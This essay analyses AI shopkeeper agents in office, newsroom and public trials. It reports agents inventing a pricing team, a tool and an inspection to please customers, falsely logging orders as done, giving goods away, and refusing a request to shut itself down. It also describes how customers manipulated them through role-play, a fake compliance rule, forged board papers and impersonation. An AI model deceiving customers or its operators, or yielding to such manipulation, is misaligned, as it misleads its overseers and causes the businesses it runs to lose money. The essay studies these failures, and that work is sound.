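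This makes sense for an agent that had planned to abolish discount codes and dropped the plan within days. The standing instructions are present for every request, so a procedure written there doesn't depend on the agent remembering what it learned last week.

The price check probably also helped because it came before Claudius had offered anything, whereas Seymour often joined the discussion when a customer was already hoping for an exception. A checklist also let Claudius stay agreeable, since it could look up a supplier's price, add a margin and pass on the result without refusing anybody. To follow an instruction to be tough, it would have to change its character, which seems to be harder to achieve.

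In a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them in December 2025. Each agent had $100 to spend, and people had no say once the trading began. Anthropic ran four parallel markets, one that counted and three for comparison. In the market that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the four markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

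Some participants had asked their agents to bargain hard, others to be nice to colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in advance. Once Anthropic accounted for those, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sale prices, on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. The choice of model did affect prices. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12.

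This fits the disappointing record of a manager that Andon Labs had told to be super capitalistic, but the evidence is only indirect. The agents in Project Deal were bargaining with other Claude agents, which weren't testing how far they could push a shopkeeper. Opus is also a larger model than Haiku, so the difference between them may not predict the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5. Instructions did have some effect in the shop, since Anthropic reports that better prompts reduced the unwise discounts. A model may follow an instruction about what to do in a given situation more reliably than one about what sort of trader to be.

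### Onions, gold bars and a disputed election

The procedures covered ordinary orders, and employees who wanted to cause trouble moved on to requests that weren't ordinary.

A product engineer asked whether Claudius would agree now on a price for a large amount of onions to be bought in January. Seymour responded enthusiastically and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in all. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the shop would pay the difference if the price had risen, or receive it if the price had fallen. Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans contracts of this kind. Seymour cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach".

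The agents had done their research. Seymour had found two wholesalers, noted a range of $0.50 to $0.80 from one of them and chosen the middle. At $0.80 the shop would have owed the engineer $60. The shop was taking on this risk for no fee, so even a legal version of the contract would have had no expected profit if the estimate was right. Yet the shop's manager insisted on a 50% margin. The price check worked as designed, but nothing prompted either agent to ask whether the shop should be making the deal at all.

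Employees also tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of them succeeded. Underpricing gold is worse than underpricing snacks, because buyers can resell it immediately and appetite doesn't limit how much they want. Anyone can look up what a bar is worth, so the buyer and seller have little surplus to share, and the customer gains each dollar the shop gives up by selling below the market price.

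An employee reported seeing several people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way to identify them. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. When a colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's legal minimum, Claudius replied that the CEO would have had to approve it anyway. This was poor judgment, but a shopkeeper that simply wanted to please whoever it was talking to would probably have offered a better wage.

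The most complete deception happened when Claudius was running a vote on what to name the new chief executive. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, which Claudius accepted without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius ended up announcing that Mihir had been elected to run the business. Anthropic says that the project's overseers had to take back control. Petersson, who remembers Mihir resigning the next day, told Latent Space that another voter persuaded Claudius that every Apple employee backed his suggestion, which received 164,000 votes as a result.

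In the vote, Claudius believed a claim that it should have doubted after a moment's thought. Nobody was appealing to its kindness, and knowing what a product cost would not have prevented the mistake. The vote is therefore better evidence of gullibility than any of the refunds, and it happened after the tools and models had begun to improve.

### Too many changes at once

Claudius probably sold fewer items below cost because it could now see the cost and had to check the price, since the failure was specific and the mechanism is simple. The effects of the other changes to the shop can't be separated, because the changes came too close together and Anthropic had no second shop running on the old set-up for comparison.

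The customers changed as well. Anthropic says that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, partly because they had moved on to other tricks, and that attempts to break the system slowed after many months. Fewer requests for discounts would mean fewer discounts even if Claudius were just as willing to grant them. Ruling this out would require knowing the share of requests it granted at each stage, and Anthropic has published such a ratio only for the requests that Claudius passed on to Seymour.

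The new offices could have helped show whether the improvement came from the agent or from employees losing interest. Employees in San Francisco were growing bored with their machine, while those in New York and London were getting their first. A burst of discounts in the new cities would have pointed to boredom as a cause, and its absence would have pointed to the agent. Anthropic's profit chart combines all the locations, so it doesn't show whether such a burst occurred. The company also sought new customers by giving Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*.

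## Store credit sold at a loss in Andon Labs' office machines

While Anthropic was adjusting Claudius, Andon Labs also had language models running machines in other companies' offices. At the end of August 2025, it reported total sales of a little over $14,000 across all seven of its machines. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help.

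Claudius's published instructions didn't mention discounts, which partly excuses the ones it gave in the spring. But Andon Labs says its other agents commonly made two mistakes, giving discounts against explicit instructions and estimating prices too optimistically.

The largest losses, at least on paper, came from a promotion called Happy Hour. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched it to raise sales and priced everything at $1, including expensive special orders the shop had not yet bought. Andon Labs doesn't name the office.

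### $50,000 of credit for no money

A customer whom the report calls Mark saw nothing in stock that he wanted and asked if he could buy credit to use later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1, though he hadn't asked for a discount. It may have priced the credit at $1 because everything else on the menu cost $1.

Store credit is a debt, since the shop takes money now and owes goods later. Suppose the shop's goods cost it half of what it charges for them. Honouring $50 of credit then costs $25, and the shop has received $1. If Mark values the goods at their shelf price, the surplus is $25 and the seller's share of it is

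(1 − 25) / (50 − 25) = −96%

Giving away the bag of nuts in the earlier example came to only −50%.

A second customer, Ben, said he would love to buy 1,000 of these credits for $1,000, to give the business some capital. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000. That would have been a perfectly good deal, because the shop would have had the cash early and owed no more than it had received. Ben asked it to do the maths correctly. The agent replied that he was absolutely right and worked out the new total:

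1,000 × $50 = $50,000

Ben's correction was accurate, given the rate the agent had offered Mark. A human shopkeeper would have concluded from the total that something was wrong with the rate. The agent kept the rate and apologised for its own interpretation as a misunderstanding, although it was the only sound one anyone had proposed.

Moments later, it let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was supposed to be buying with it. He had also placed $13 of Happy Hour orders, so the agent calculated his remaining credit as

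$50,000 − $1,000 − $13 = $48,987

Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000. Counting the credit at face value, the shop would have lost that much even if Ben had paid in cash, since it would have held $1,000 and owed $50,000. But the up-front capital was the deal's only attraction for the shop, and now it wasn't getting any. Ben had risked nothing, and his remaining credit was about three and a half times the total sales of all seven machines to date.

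Careless discounts are much safer than careless store credit, because a discount can't lose the shop more than it paid for the goods. Ben could make his credit as large as he liked by changing one number in a message.

### A Cybertruck for a dollar

During the same promotion, a customer named Adam asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup truck, was on the menu. The agent said it was, for $1, and added it to an order that already contained a $10 bundle and three tungsten cubes at $1 each, bringing the total to $14.

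Nobody in these exchanges, as Andon Labs published them, told the agent an obvious lie about the facts. Mark wanted to pay in advance, and Adam asked a question. Ben pushed harder, but with flattery and a correct multiplication. So this isn't much like the legal influencer case, where Claudius believed something false. It also doesn't look much like generosity, because a generous seller knows that it is giving something up, whereas this agent called Ben's purchase an incredible investment and credited Adam's order with "LEGENDARY business impact".

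The remaining explanation is incompetence, though of an odd kind, because the agent's arithmetic was correct. Petersson described a similar problem in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He said a model can identify an action as bad or illegal if you ask it directly, but won't recognise this if you trick it into taking the action. He was talking about attempts to manipulate the agents, but the same gap would explain how an agent can subtract $13 from $49,000 and still not recognise that it is ruining the shop.

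The agents could also spend recklessly when no customer benefited. Petersson recalled one that tried to buy five items at about $500 each and got an error because it had only around $1,600. It then bought three, leaving it with about $100.

The report has a better example of gullibility. Some people created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and used it to persuade an agent to agree to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only users' names, so it had little chance of spotting the impostor, but the $5 price should have made it suspicious no matter who was asking. No laptops were sold, because a person still had to approve the final purchase.

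### Scores for trust and business

During Happy Hour, the agent began every message by rating the customer out of ten for "trust" and "business", because a customer had asked it to. Mark got nine for both when he asked about credit. Ben got ten for both, and his scores stayed the same while he was using store credit to pay for his store credit. Adam, who only wanted a truck, got eight for trust and six for business.

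Andon Labs thinks the agent focused far more on these scores than on profit. The agent's summary of the promotion supports this, since the first result it listed was "massive customer loyalty and trust", with ratings of nine to ten. The agent left out Adam's rating and treated the others, which it had given to customers itself, as evidence that the business was doing well.

It is less clear that the scores caused the giveaways. An agent that was already eager to please would have given high scores anyway, and Claudius gave plenty away without a scoring system. But the scores could plausibly have made things worse, because a language model writes each message as a continuation of the text before it, and here that text was full of recent messages praising customers for taking the shop's money.

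*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift (an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given), tested this mechanism by swapping two models' histories. GPT-4o mini, which had drifted most, drifted less when it continued from a record of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actions, and Sonnet, which had drifted least, began to drift when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but based on these and other tests, the study concludes that agents drift mainly by continuing the pattern in their history. If so, the customer who asked for the scores may have done more damage than Ben, possibly without meaning to.

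### What happened when someone asked about the money

Eventually somebody asked the agent whether Happy Hour was financially viable, and it sent Andon Labs an urgent financial alert. It estimated that the goods it had sold cost $493,345, against revenue of $40, and mentioned a warning from Craig, a "trusted advisor". It asked whether it should revise some pending orders to avoid insolvency, and eventually cancelled orders from the promotion.

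The alert's account of the cash is hard to reconcile with the agent's earlier agreement to let Ben pay with credit. In the alert, the agent reported a balance of about $1,001, described Ben's $1,000 as a major cash injection and wrote that the shop would be at risk of bankruptcy without it. If Ben paid with credit, he added no cash. He may have paid by card after all, and Andon Labs may have left out the message that showed it. Alternatively, the software that tracked the balance may have recorded the credit as a payment, or the agent may have repeated its earlier description of Ben as an investor. The balance matches Ben's $1,000 plus the $1 that Mark would have paid, but that sum leaves out the $40 of revenue.

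The alert also omits the $48,987 in goods that the shop now owed Ben. The agent warned of insolvency while still counting Ben, its largest creditor, as its main source of funds. Andon Labs doesn't say whether it honoured the credit. Because a person checked purchases, the half-million dollars of orders and most of the credit were never likely to become real losses.

### Reminders of the profit goal

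Andon Labs has found from cases like this one that reminding an agent of its profit goal, and asking it to think about whether its plans are feasible, can effectively counter exploitative requests. Its staff and well-meaning customers sometimes do this.

The Happy Hour agent changed course after the question about viability and estimated its costs, which it could presumably have done before selling the truck. This suggests that it needed prompting more than information. But a reminder may work only until the next customer asks for something, as happened with Claudius's plan to abolish discount codes. Andon Labs gives no figures on how often reminders work or for how long.

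Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured the effect of reminders in a different setting. They had three open models play customers in simulated retail and airline conversations, and restated the customer's goal at the fourth and seventh turns. Their measure of drift, D, was how far a model's word-by-word probabilities lay from those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model given the same goal. They then fitted the change in drift from one turn to the next as

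ΔD = a + bD

When b is negative, drift tends to stop growing once it reaches −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, reminders lowered this level by about 14%, from 20.4 to 17.6. Drift usually fell right after a reminder but sometimes resumed later.

A shop would therefore probably have to keep reminding its agent. But these were fairly weak models, and staying close to GPT-4.1 doesn't necessarily make money. Andon Labs already sends its agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions, mainly so that it can monitor them. These messages didn't prevent Happy Hour, although the whole promotion could have fitted between two of them.

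Another option is to state the goal more forcefully at the start. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested this in a stock-trading simulation where other messages pressured the agents to abandon their goal. A more explicit system prompt helped some models keep to the goal, but the effect varied between model families.

### An invented pricing team

Claudius had responded to complaints about fairness by handing out discount codes. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, handled such a complaint differently. Petersson told the agent that he seemed to be the only customer who didn't work for the host company, and that he feared the prices favoured those who did. He asked who on its team made sure prices were fair to everyone.

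The agent told Petersson about a team that did not exist, made up of a pricing lead, a procurement specialist, a compliance officer and a business analyst, and said that at least two of them had a say in every price change. When Petersson asked for their names, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had none and should not make up real ones. It settled on "generic" names and sent him four. Its reasoning also included a note to mention that "we value fairness".

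An honest answer would have been that the agent set the prices itself. The agent could also easily have made the prices fair by checking whether staff were paying less than Petersson for the same items and charging everyone the same price. It did offer to show him the price list and what the items had cost, which was the only useful part of its reply, but it didn't investigate or change any prices.

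Claudius's codes left the person who complained better off, even if they were bad for the shop, while Petersson got a description of fairness and paid the same as before. How well a model talks about fairness is therefore weak evidence of how fairly it will treat customers. Both agents gave customers roughly what they had mentioned. Claudius's customers mentioned codes and got codes, and Petersson asked about a team and got one.

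According to Andon Labs, practically all the deception it found followed this pattern, in which an agent invents something to please a customer. The same model made up a monthly safety inspection and the date of the next one. An agent on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts. It stuck to the story even after Backlund accused it of lying and raised the possibility of shutting it down, when the story could no longer have pleased anyone.

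### Incidents without rates

Andon Labs chose the excerpts in its report, changed the names and cut messages that it considered irrelevant. In a post announcing the report, Andon Labs (2025) said it intended to share "alarming incidents" periodically. That is a reasonable aim for a safety report, but such incidents are a poor sample of ordinary trading. But shortly before publication, Petersson, one of the founders, said in his podcast interview that the same monitoring had found nothing concerning.

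The report doesn't give the number of discount requests each model received or granted. Five of its eight examples come from Claude Sonnet 4, but two of those are about the same Happy Hour, and Andon Labs doesn't say how many machines ran on each model. Sonnet 4 may have been unusually easy to exploit, or it may just have served the most customers.

Andon Labs also had a machine in the office of xAI, the company that makes the Grok models. Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, thought Grok was harder to manipulate than Claude and talked more like a salesman, but he had no figures for this. He also suspected that customers adapted to the model, and that xAI's staff tried more sophisticated tricks while Anthropic's treated Claudius more like a pet. If so, even a count of successful tricks at each office wouldn't have been a fair comparison.

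## Trials with journalists as customers

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic lent Claudius to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after the machine, describes the trial in her *Journal* article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The shop was a cabinet with a large fridge bolted to the side and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so it relied on its customers' honesty and a security camera that Stern fixed to the top. She unpacked the deliveries, filled the shelves and recorded what was in stock. Claudius began with $1,000.

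Anthropic supplied both of its set-ups in turn. Claudius ran for about a week on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model it had used in the spring, and then on Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash as its manager. Sonnet 3.7 lost more than $1,000 in about a week with the journalists, whereas it had lost a little over $200 in a month with Anthropic's own employees. So a shopkeeper's losses seem to depend heavily on who its customers are.

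### From a handful of customers to seventy

At first only a few of Stern's colleagues could message Claudius, and it was strict with them. It agreed to stock beef sticks but refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". It turned down cigarettes because of age restrictions and licensing, and raised concerns about selling underwear from an office vending machine.

Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. She writes that Claudius's defences weakened the more they negotiated with it. During the trial it offered to buy cigarettes and underwear after all, as well as stun guns and pepper spray. In Anthropic's office, Claudius had reportedly refused weapons and drugs. At the newspaper, persistent customers overcame a refusal on legal grounds, although Stern doesn't report that any cigarettes or stun guns arrived.

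Claudius needn't have become any weaker for this to happen. Suppose that each pushy message has a small chance q of persuading it to make everything free. The chance that at least one of n messages succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose each message has a 1% chance of persuading the model to set a price to zero. If everyone sends ten messages, five people have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, and seventy people have a 99.9% chance. The figures are invented, and real messages aren't independent, since a good persuader builds on earlier ones. But a price of zero on the touch screen applies to everybody, so the newsroom needed to succeed only once. The model may have seemed strict early on mainly because few people had tried to persuade it.

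### A Soviet vending machine

The investigations reporter Katherine Long persuaded Claudius that it was a 1962 Soviet machine in a basement at Moscow State University. This took hours, and they exchanged more than 140 messages. Claudius then announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", a two-hour period the following Monday when everything in the machine would be free.

Long combined role-play with persistence, and the two probably worked in different ways. Language models are good at continuing a story in character, and Claudius was already playing a part, since little except its system prompt made it a shopkeeper. Long offered it another part in which charging for snacks made less sense. Persistence added no information about the shop. The shop's costs and Claudius's instructions stayed the same throughout, so any good reason Claudius had to charge for crisps at the start still applied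 at the end.

Claudius seems to have found a way to give Long what she wanted while still sounding like a business. Its announcement presented the giveaway as research into how a market behaves without prices, which had little to do with what customers needed. The Happy Hour agent similarly described its ruinous credit sale as an investment. Of the incidents at the newspaper, this one is the most plausibly explained by kindness, because nobody deceived Claudius about who was entitled to decide. Long claimed no authority over the shop, and a shopkeeper may hold a promotion. But a kind shopkeeper probably wouldn't have needed 140 messages.

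### An invented compliance rule

The free period was supposed to be short. Rob Barry, the *Wall Street Journal*'s director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking one of the paper's rules about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. The rule was fake, which Stern thinks was clear. Barry demanded that Claudius stop charging for goods, and Claudius set every price on the machine to zero.

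Claudius was wrong about who could decide, but the mistake had a reasonable basis. Barry was a senior member of staff, and Claudius was operating in his employer's Slack, where the employer's rules could well apply to what it wrote. Breaking a rule about identities might oblige a shopkeeper to delete a message, but it is hard to see why it would require giving away crisps. Claudius could have accepted Barry's rule as genuine, apologised for the disclosure and kept charging.

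An agent that put no weight on its customers' welfare might still have complied to avoid breaking a rule. An appeal to rules is also more dangerous to a seller than a plea for a discount, because the seller can grant a plea in part, with 10% off or a free bag of crisps, but can't negotiate a price if it accepts that charging is banned.

### The PlayStation, the fish and the wine

Claudius also agreed that week to buy a PlayStation 5, bottles of Manischewitz wine and a live betta fish. It agreed to the PlayStation for "marketing purposes", according to the Wall Street Journal. All the items arrived, and Claudius gave them away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red.

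The marketing argument, like the influencer's in the spring, gave Claudius a business reason for a gift. If Claudius accepted that reason, it was wrong about how the PlayStation would affect sales, which is a different mistake from being wrong about who was in charge. Stern doesn't report what anyone told Claudius about the fish.

In the first version of the set-up, a human had to approve each of Claudius's purchases. At the newspaper that human was Stern, so she presumably approved the PlayStation. In Anthropic's office, Andon Labs had reviewed the larger purchases and would have stopped a sufficiently silly one. Stern, however, was writing an article about what Claudius would do if people let it, which gave her a good reason to approve silly purchases such as the fish. The two shops' losses are therefore not quite comparable.

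The headline of Stern's article puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, but the text puts it at more than $1,000. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which sells for around $500, so the smaller figure may be the loss after the refund.

One morning Stern found a colleague searching the side of the machine for cash that Claudius had falsely said it had left there for her. As with the invented Venmo account in the spring, nobody gained anything from the false claim.

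### The forged board papers

With Sonnet 4.5 and the manager in place, the shop started charging again. Seymour Cash wrote that it had stopped the free promotion and was waiting for sales. Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 without asking a human, a limit too low for another PlayStation. For a while, it rejected requests for lower prices and special items.

Long came back with a PDF showing that the shop was a public-benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose besides profit) registered in Delaware, whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She also posted notes of a board meeting that had never happened. The notes named people in the Slack channel as directors and recorded votes to suspend Seymour's approval powers and temporarily halt all for-profit vending.

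The messages that the Wall Street Journal printed contradict The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*, which reports that both agents accepted the resolution without question. Claudius warned Seymour that the notes appeared to be fabricated and called them a fraud attempt. Seymour told Claudius to accept no instructions based on the notes unless Long got one of four named people to confirm the meeting on the record. If she couldn't, Claudius was to denounce the notes publicly. Seymour accepted the board's decision only after more discussion with Claudius, and everything was free again.

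Stern doesn't print the messages in which Seymour changed its mind, so it is unclear whether anyone confirmed the meeting. Seymour was right to ask for verification, but confirmation would have been easy to get because it asked people who stood to get free snacks and probably knew the meeting was a joke. It listed Rob, Ashley, Caitlin and Joanna. Rob appears to be Barry, who had invented the compliance rule, and Joanna appears to be Stern herself. Anthropic and Andon Labs had set up the business, and either could have told Seymour that there was no board.

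Forged authority differs from the other tricks because Seymour would have been right to obey if the papers had been real. A manager should stop charging when its board tells it to, and an AI agent should give way when the people entitled to overrule it do so. Making Seymour less willing to obey would therefore have been a poor fix. It needed a reliable way to find out who its superiors were, instead of trusting a PDF posted by a customer.

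The agents had recognised the fraud, so deception about who had authority can't fully explain what they did. Claudius may have persuaded its manager to go along, as it often had in Anthropic's office. The forged mission statement would have made this easier by making customers' enjoyment part of the job, which an agent already inclined to please people could treat as permission.

### Was the context window full?

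Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius might have unravelled because its context window had filled up. The model can more easily lose track of its goals and limits as instructions, conversations and history accumulate there. Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, added that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the public version of Claude.

The first explanation fits the collapse after the channel opened to 70 people, who would write far more than a handful. It fits the board papers less well. Claudius had identified the forgery as soon as it saw it, and Seymour had just ordered a check, so these messages were among the newest in the conversation. If the newspaper's second version also split Claudius into branches for separate Slack threads, as Andon Labs' redesign did, each branch would have had less irrelevant text to deal with.

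Andon Labs had studied a similar explanation nine months earlier. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) let each simulated shopkeeper see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of a word). Across nine models, the average day on which this memory filled up had a correlation of only 0.167 with the average day on which the agent stopped selling anything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped an average of 86 days before its memory was full. Backlund and Petersson concluded that longer input could not by itself explain the breakdowns.

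That conclusion is probably right, but the correlation is weak support for it. The correlation depends largely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and without that model it rises to about 0.81 among the other eight. Even a high correlation would be hard to interpret, because each run ended after at most 2,000 messages. An agent that writes more messages per simulated day fills its memory in fewer days and also has fewer days to sell anything.

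Backlund and Petersson also ran a better test, in which they varied the size of the memory directly. Agents running on GPT-4o mini did best with 10,000 tokens, worse with 30,000 and worst with 60,000. Each size had only five runs and the results varied a lot, but they suggest that extra text can do harm even when the model has plenty of room for it. Backlund may have been referring to this when he told Latent Space in 2026 that very full context windows had "crashed the models". He added that AI companies weren't yet training models for long contexts at the time.

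None of this tested persuasion, however, because no customer ever talked to those agents. They mostly failed by assuming that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. In the newsroom, the text that filled Claudius's context window, including Long's 140 messages, was also meant to persuade it.

An experiment could separate the effect of a long history from that of persuasion. Andon Labs could show the forged papers to many fresh copies of the agent, some with an empty history, some with a long history of routine snack orders, and some with an equally long history of haggling and role-play. If the snack orders made the agent give in more often, length would be part of the cause, and shorter histories or better notes would help. If only the haggling did, the cause would be persuasion, and these changes would help only by removing the persuader's arguments. Anthropic could also publish how full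 the context window was when Seymour accepted the coup. Neither company has reported such a test.

The guardrail explanation is easier to test, by repeating the experiment with the public version of Claude. Weaker guardrails could plausibly explain the offers of stun guns and cigarettes, since AI companies build safeguards against dangerous and illegal requests. It is less obvious why a public model would have a guardrail against giving away crisps. Anthropic's own explanation, that training for helpfulness made its agents too eager to please, accounts for the free crisps better and doesn't require a full context window. But it doesn't explain why Claudius was strict at the start, unless a longer conversation or a larger crowd gives the agent more chances to give in.

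### Fortune's agent, Vendo

Andon Labs let another newsroom try an agent before *Fortune*'s summit for chief operating officers in Arizona in early June 2026. About 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters used the agent, called Vendo, to obtain essential items for attendees. Lichtenberg reports that they too tried to break it immediately.

Vendo refused to get the journalists firearms, edible insects or marijuana, which is legal in Arizona. One editor had Claude write a fake letter on the hotel's letterhead that named senior *Fortune* staff and included an instruction to treat the request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected that too. Petersson said he was relieved, because it shouldn't be that easy to get illegal goods from an AI.

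His remark suggests that the letter was meant to authorise something illegal, though Lichtenberg doesn't say what. If so, Vendo could have refused without spotting the forgery, just as Claudius refused to sell methamphetamine in the spring. Long's papers asked for free snacks, which are legal to give away, so the agents' answer depended much more on whether they thought the board was real.

The insects are harder to explain, because they are legal and fairly harmless. Vendo may have thought them a poor fit for a list of essential items, or it may have been cautious about odd requests in general. Such caution would stop a lot of trickery, but it would also annoy honest customers, and Andon Labs' later café drew complaints of that kind.

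A member of staff also asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. This may be an improvement on Seymour, which had given up its authority because of a PDF, if Vendo would still obey someone entitled to shut it down. Andon Labs had that right and a customer presumably didn't, but Lichtenberg doesn't report how Vendo would have treated the same request from the company. Petersson joked that a self-preservation instinct might be "great news".

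Vendo did much worse at the errand itself. Faced with dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and noted that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson said this happened because the agent is very good with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel.

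The false notes are worse than the forgotten orders. An agent that has forgotten an order can find it again in its notes, but if the notes list the item as bought, it has no reason to check. An overloaded agent can therefore fail its customers without showing any sign of it. Claudius had made a similar mistake in Anthropic's office, when it told customers that orders were on their way before it had contacted a supplier.

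Vendo also provides slight evidence against the context-window explanation. It was plainly handling more than it could keep track of, yet Lichtenberg reports no case of anyone talking it out of a refusal. If overload reliably weakened an agent's limits, Vendo would probably have given in at least once. But the refusals may have come early, before the requests piled up, and *Fortune* hasn't published the messages.

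### Which model, and what kind of comparison

It is unclear whether Vendo held out because it ran on a better model. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026) describes Andon Labs' technology in general as powered by Claude, without giving a version or referring to Vendo specifically. The best guess is a recent Sonnet, since Luna and Claudius both ran on one that spring, but neither Fortune nor Andon Labs has confirmed this.

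Even if the model were confirmed, the two newsroom trials wouldn't be a controlled comparison, because too much else differed. Claudius had to run a shop at a profit, and customers could argue its prices down. Vendo, as Lichtenberg describes it, was buying supplies for a conference, so it had few prices to cut, and its record is very little evidence of how generous it was. The *Journal* also had three weeks and nearly three times as many people, and its most successful trickster was willing to send scores of messages. If the Fortune editor gave up after one letter, Vendo faced a far weaker attack than Claudius did.

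The two trials weren't independent either. By 2026 Andon Labs had seen how the *Journal*'s reporters got their free snacks, and it could have added a warning about official-looking documents to Vendo's system prompt, which it hasn't published. If it did, Vendo's refusal would reflect the instructions as much as the model.

The *Journal*'s two versions are also hard to compare. Sonnet 4.5 took over after the journalists had practised on Sonnet 3.7 for a week, so it faced more experienced customers. Graham said earlier models would have done far worse, and he may be right, but both versions ended up charging nothing. Stern does not report the second version's losses separately.

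A fairer test would give each model the same instructions, the same history and the same forged letter asking for a legal item for free. If one model agreed in 30 of 50 trials and the other in 15 of 50, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

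## A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public, Andon Market in San Francisco and Andon Café in Stockholm. Until then, its agents had mostly dealt with journalists and staff at AI companies, who enjoyed testing the agents' limits, whereas ordinary customers may just want to buy something.

Both businesses have differed from Project Vend. Luna, the agent that runs the shop, has drawn complaints about high prices rather than crowds seeking free goods. Mona, the café's agent, granted a 99% discount while running on a Google model, but later, on an OpenAI model, turned down an offer that might have made the café money. Both businesses have lost money, but discounts probably explain very little of the losses.

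### Asking Luna for a price

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the shop and gave Luna a company card. Luna's only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, though the founders didn't expect the business to be lucrative (SFist, 2026). Luna decides what to sell and how much to charge (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). It also manages the human staff, and fired one of them in August (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026).

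The goods have no price tags. When customers phone for a price, Luna compliments their choice first, according to Spider's Web. A mug with the shop's logo costs $28, a handful of pistachios $14 and a bar of soap $10.

It is unclear how often customers have tried to bargain with Luna in conversations like these, or what discounts they got, if any. Claudius made most of its concessions in such conversations, so one might expect Luna to make many too. Andon Labs could find out by counting the calls in which a customer asked for a lower price and comparing Luna's first quote with what the customer paid.

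Luna would probably give away less than Claudius even if the two were equally easy to persuade. Claudius was weakest against customers who built up a story over time, and few people will do that on the phone in a boutique, with an assistant standing next to them, for a saving as small as $3 on soap. Callers also can't see what Luna charged the last customer, whereas Anthropic's employees could see on Slack what Claudius had charged others. It may also have helped that Luna started out on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than any Claudius used in 2025.

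### Prices too high to be greedy

The $48 that Luna charged for a $25 book suggests that its high prices aren't a sign that it is greedier than Claudius was.

Suppose the book cost the shop $15, and a customer who could order it elsewhere for $25 would pay up to $30 to have it at once. The surplus is $15. At a price of $29, the shop would keep $14 of that and the customer would gain $1. At $48, the customer leaves and the shop makes nothing. This is like a proposer in the ultimatum game demanding more than the whole sum. Even a responder who cares only about money would refuse, because accepting would leave them with less than they started with.

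A greedy seller would therefore want to know what the customer could pay elsewhere. Charging $48 looks more like a failure to find out, just as Claudius's cheap tungsten cubes came from a failure to find out what they cost. (The mug is a different matter. Nobody else sells it, and $28 may be a sensible price for a souvenir of a shop that an AI runs.)

Luna partly explained its pricing in *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in its voice 13 days after the opening. The post mentions having to set prices when Luna's data on the cost of goods "conflicts with market positioning". This suggests that Luna looked at costs, then adjusted its prices to suit the kind of shop it was supposed to be. The shop is on an expensive street of boutiques and yoga studios, so the adjustment would mostly have been upwards. But a model's description of its own reasons is weak evidence of why it acted, and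 the post was also publicity for the shop.

### Candles and the shop's accounts

Luna kept ordering candles. An employee said they came in every possible size, scent and shape, according to Spider's Web, citing a *New York Times* report. Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale in the shop.

Buying too many candles loses a shop money without benefiting any customer, at least until the shop marks them down. Like passing up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, it is a mistake that doesn't show whether a model is generous. Luna had already found a partial remedy in consignment deals, which its post mentions and which were probably with the local artists it had got to know. On consignment, the shop pays the supplier only when an item sells, so unsold stock takes up shelf space but costs no money.

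By late April the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Much of that presumably went on painting, fittings and the first stock. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even.

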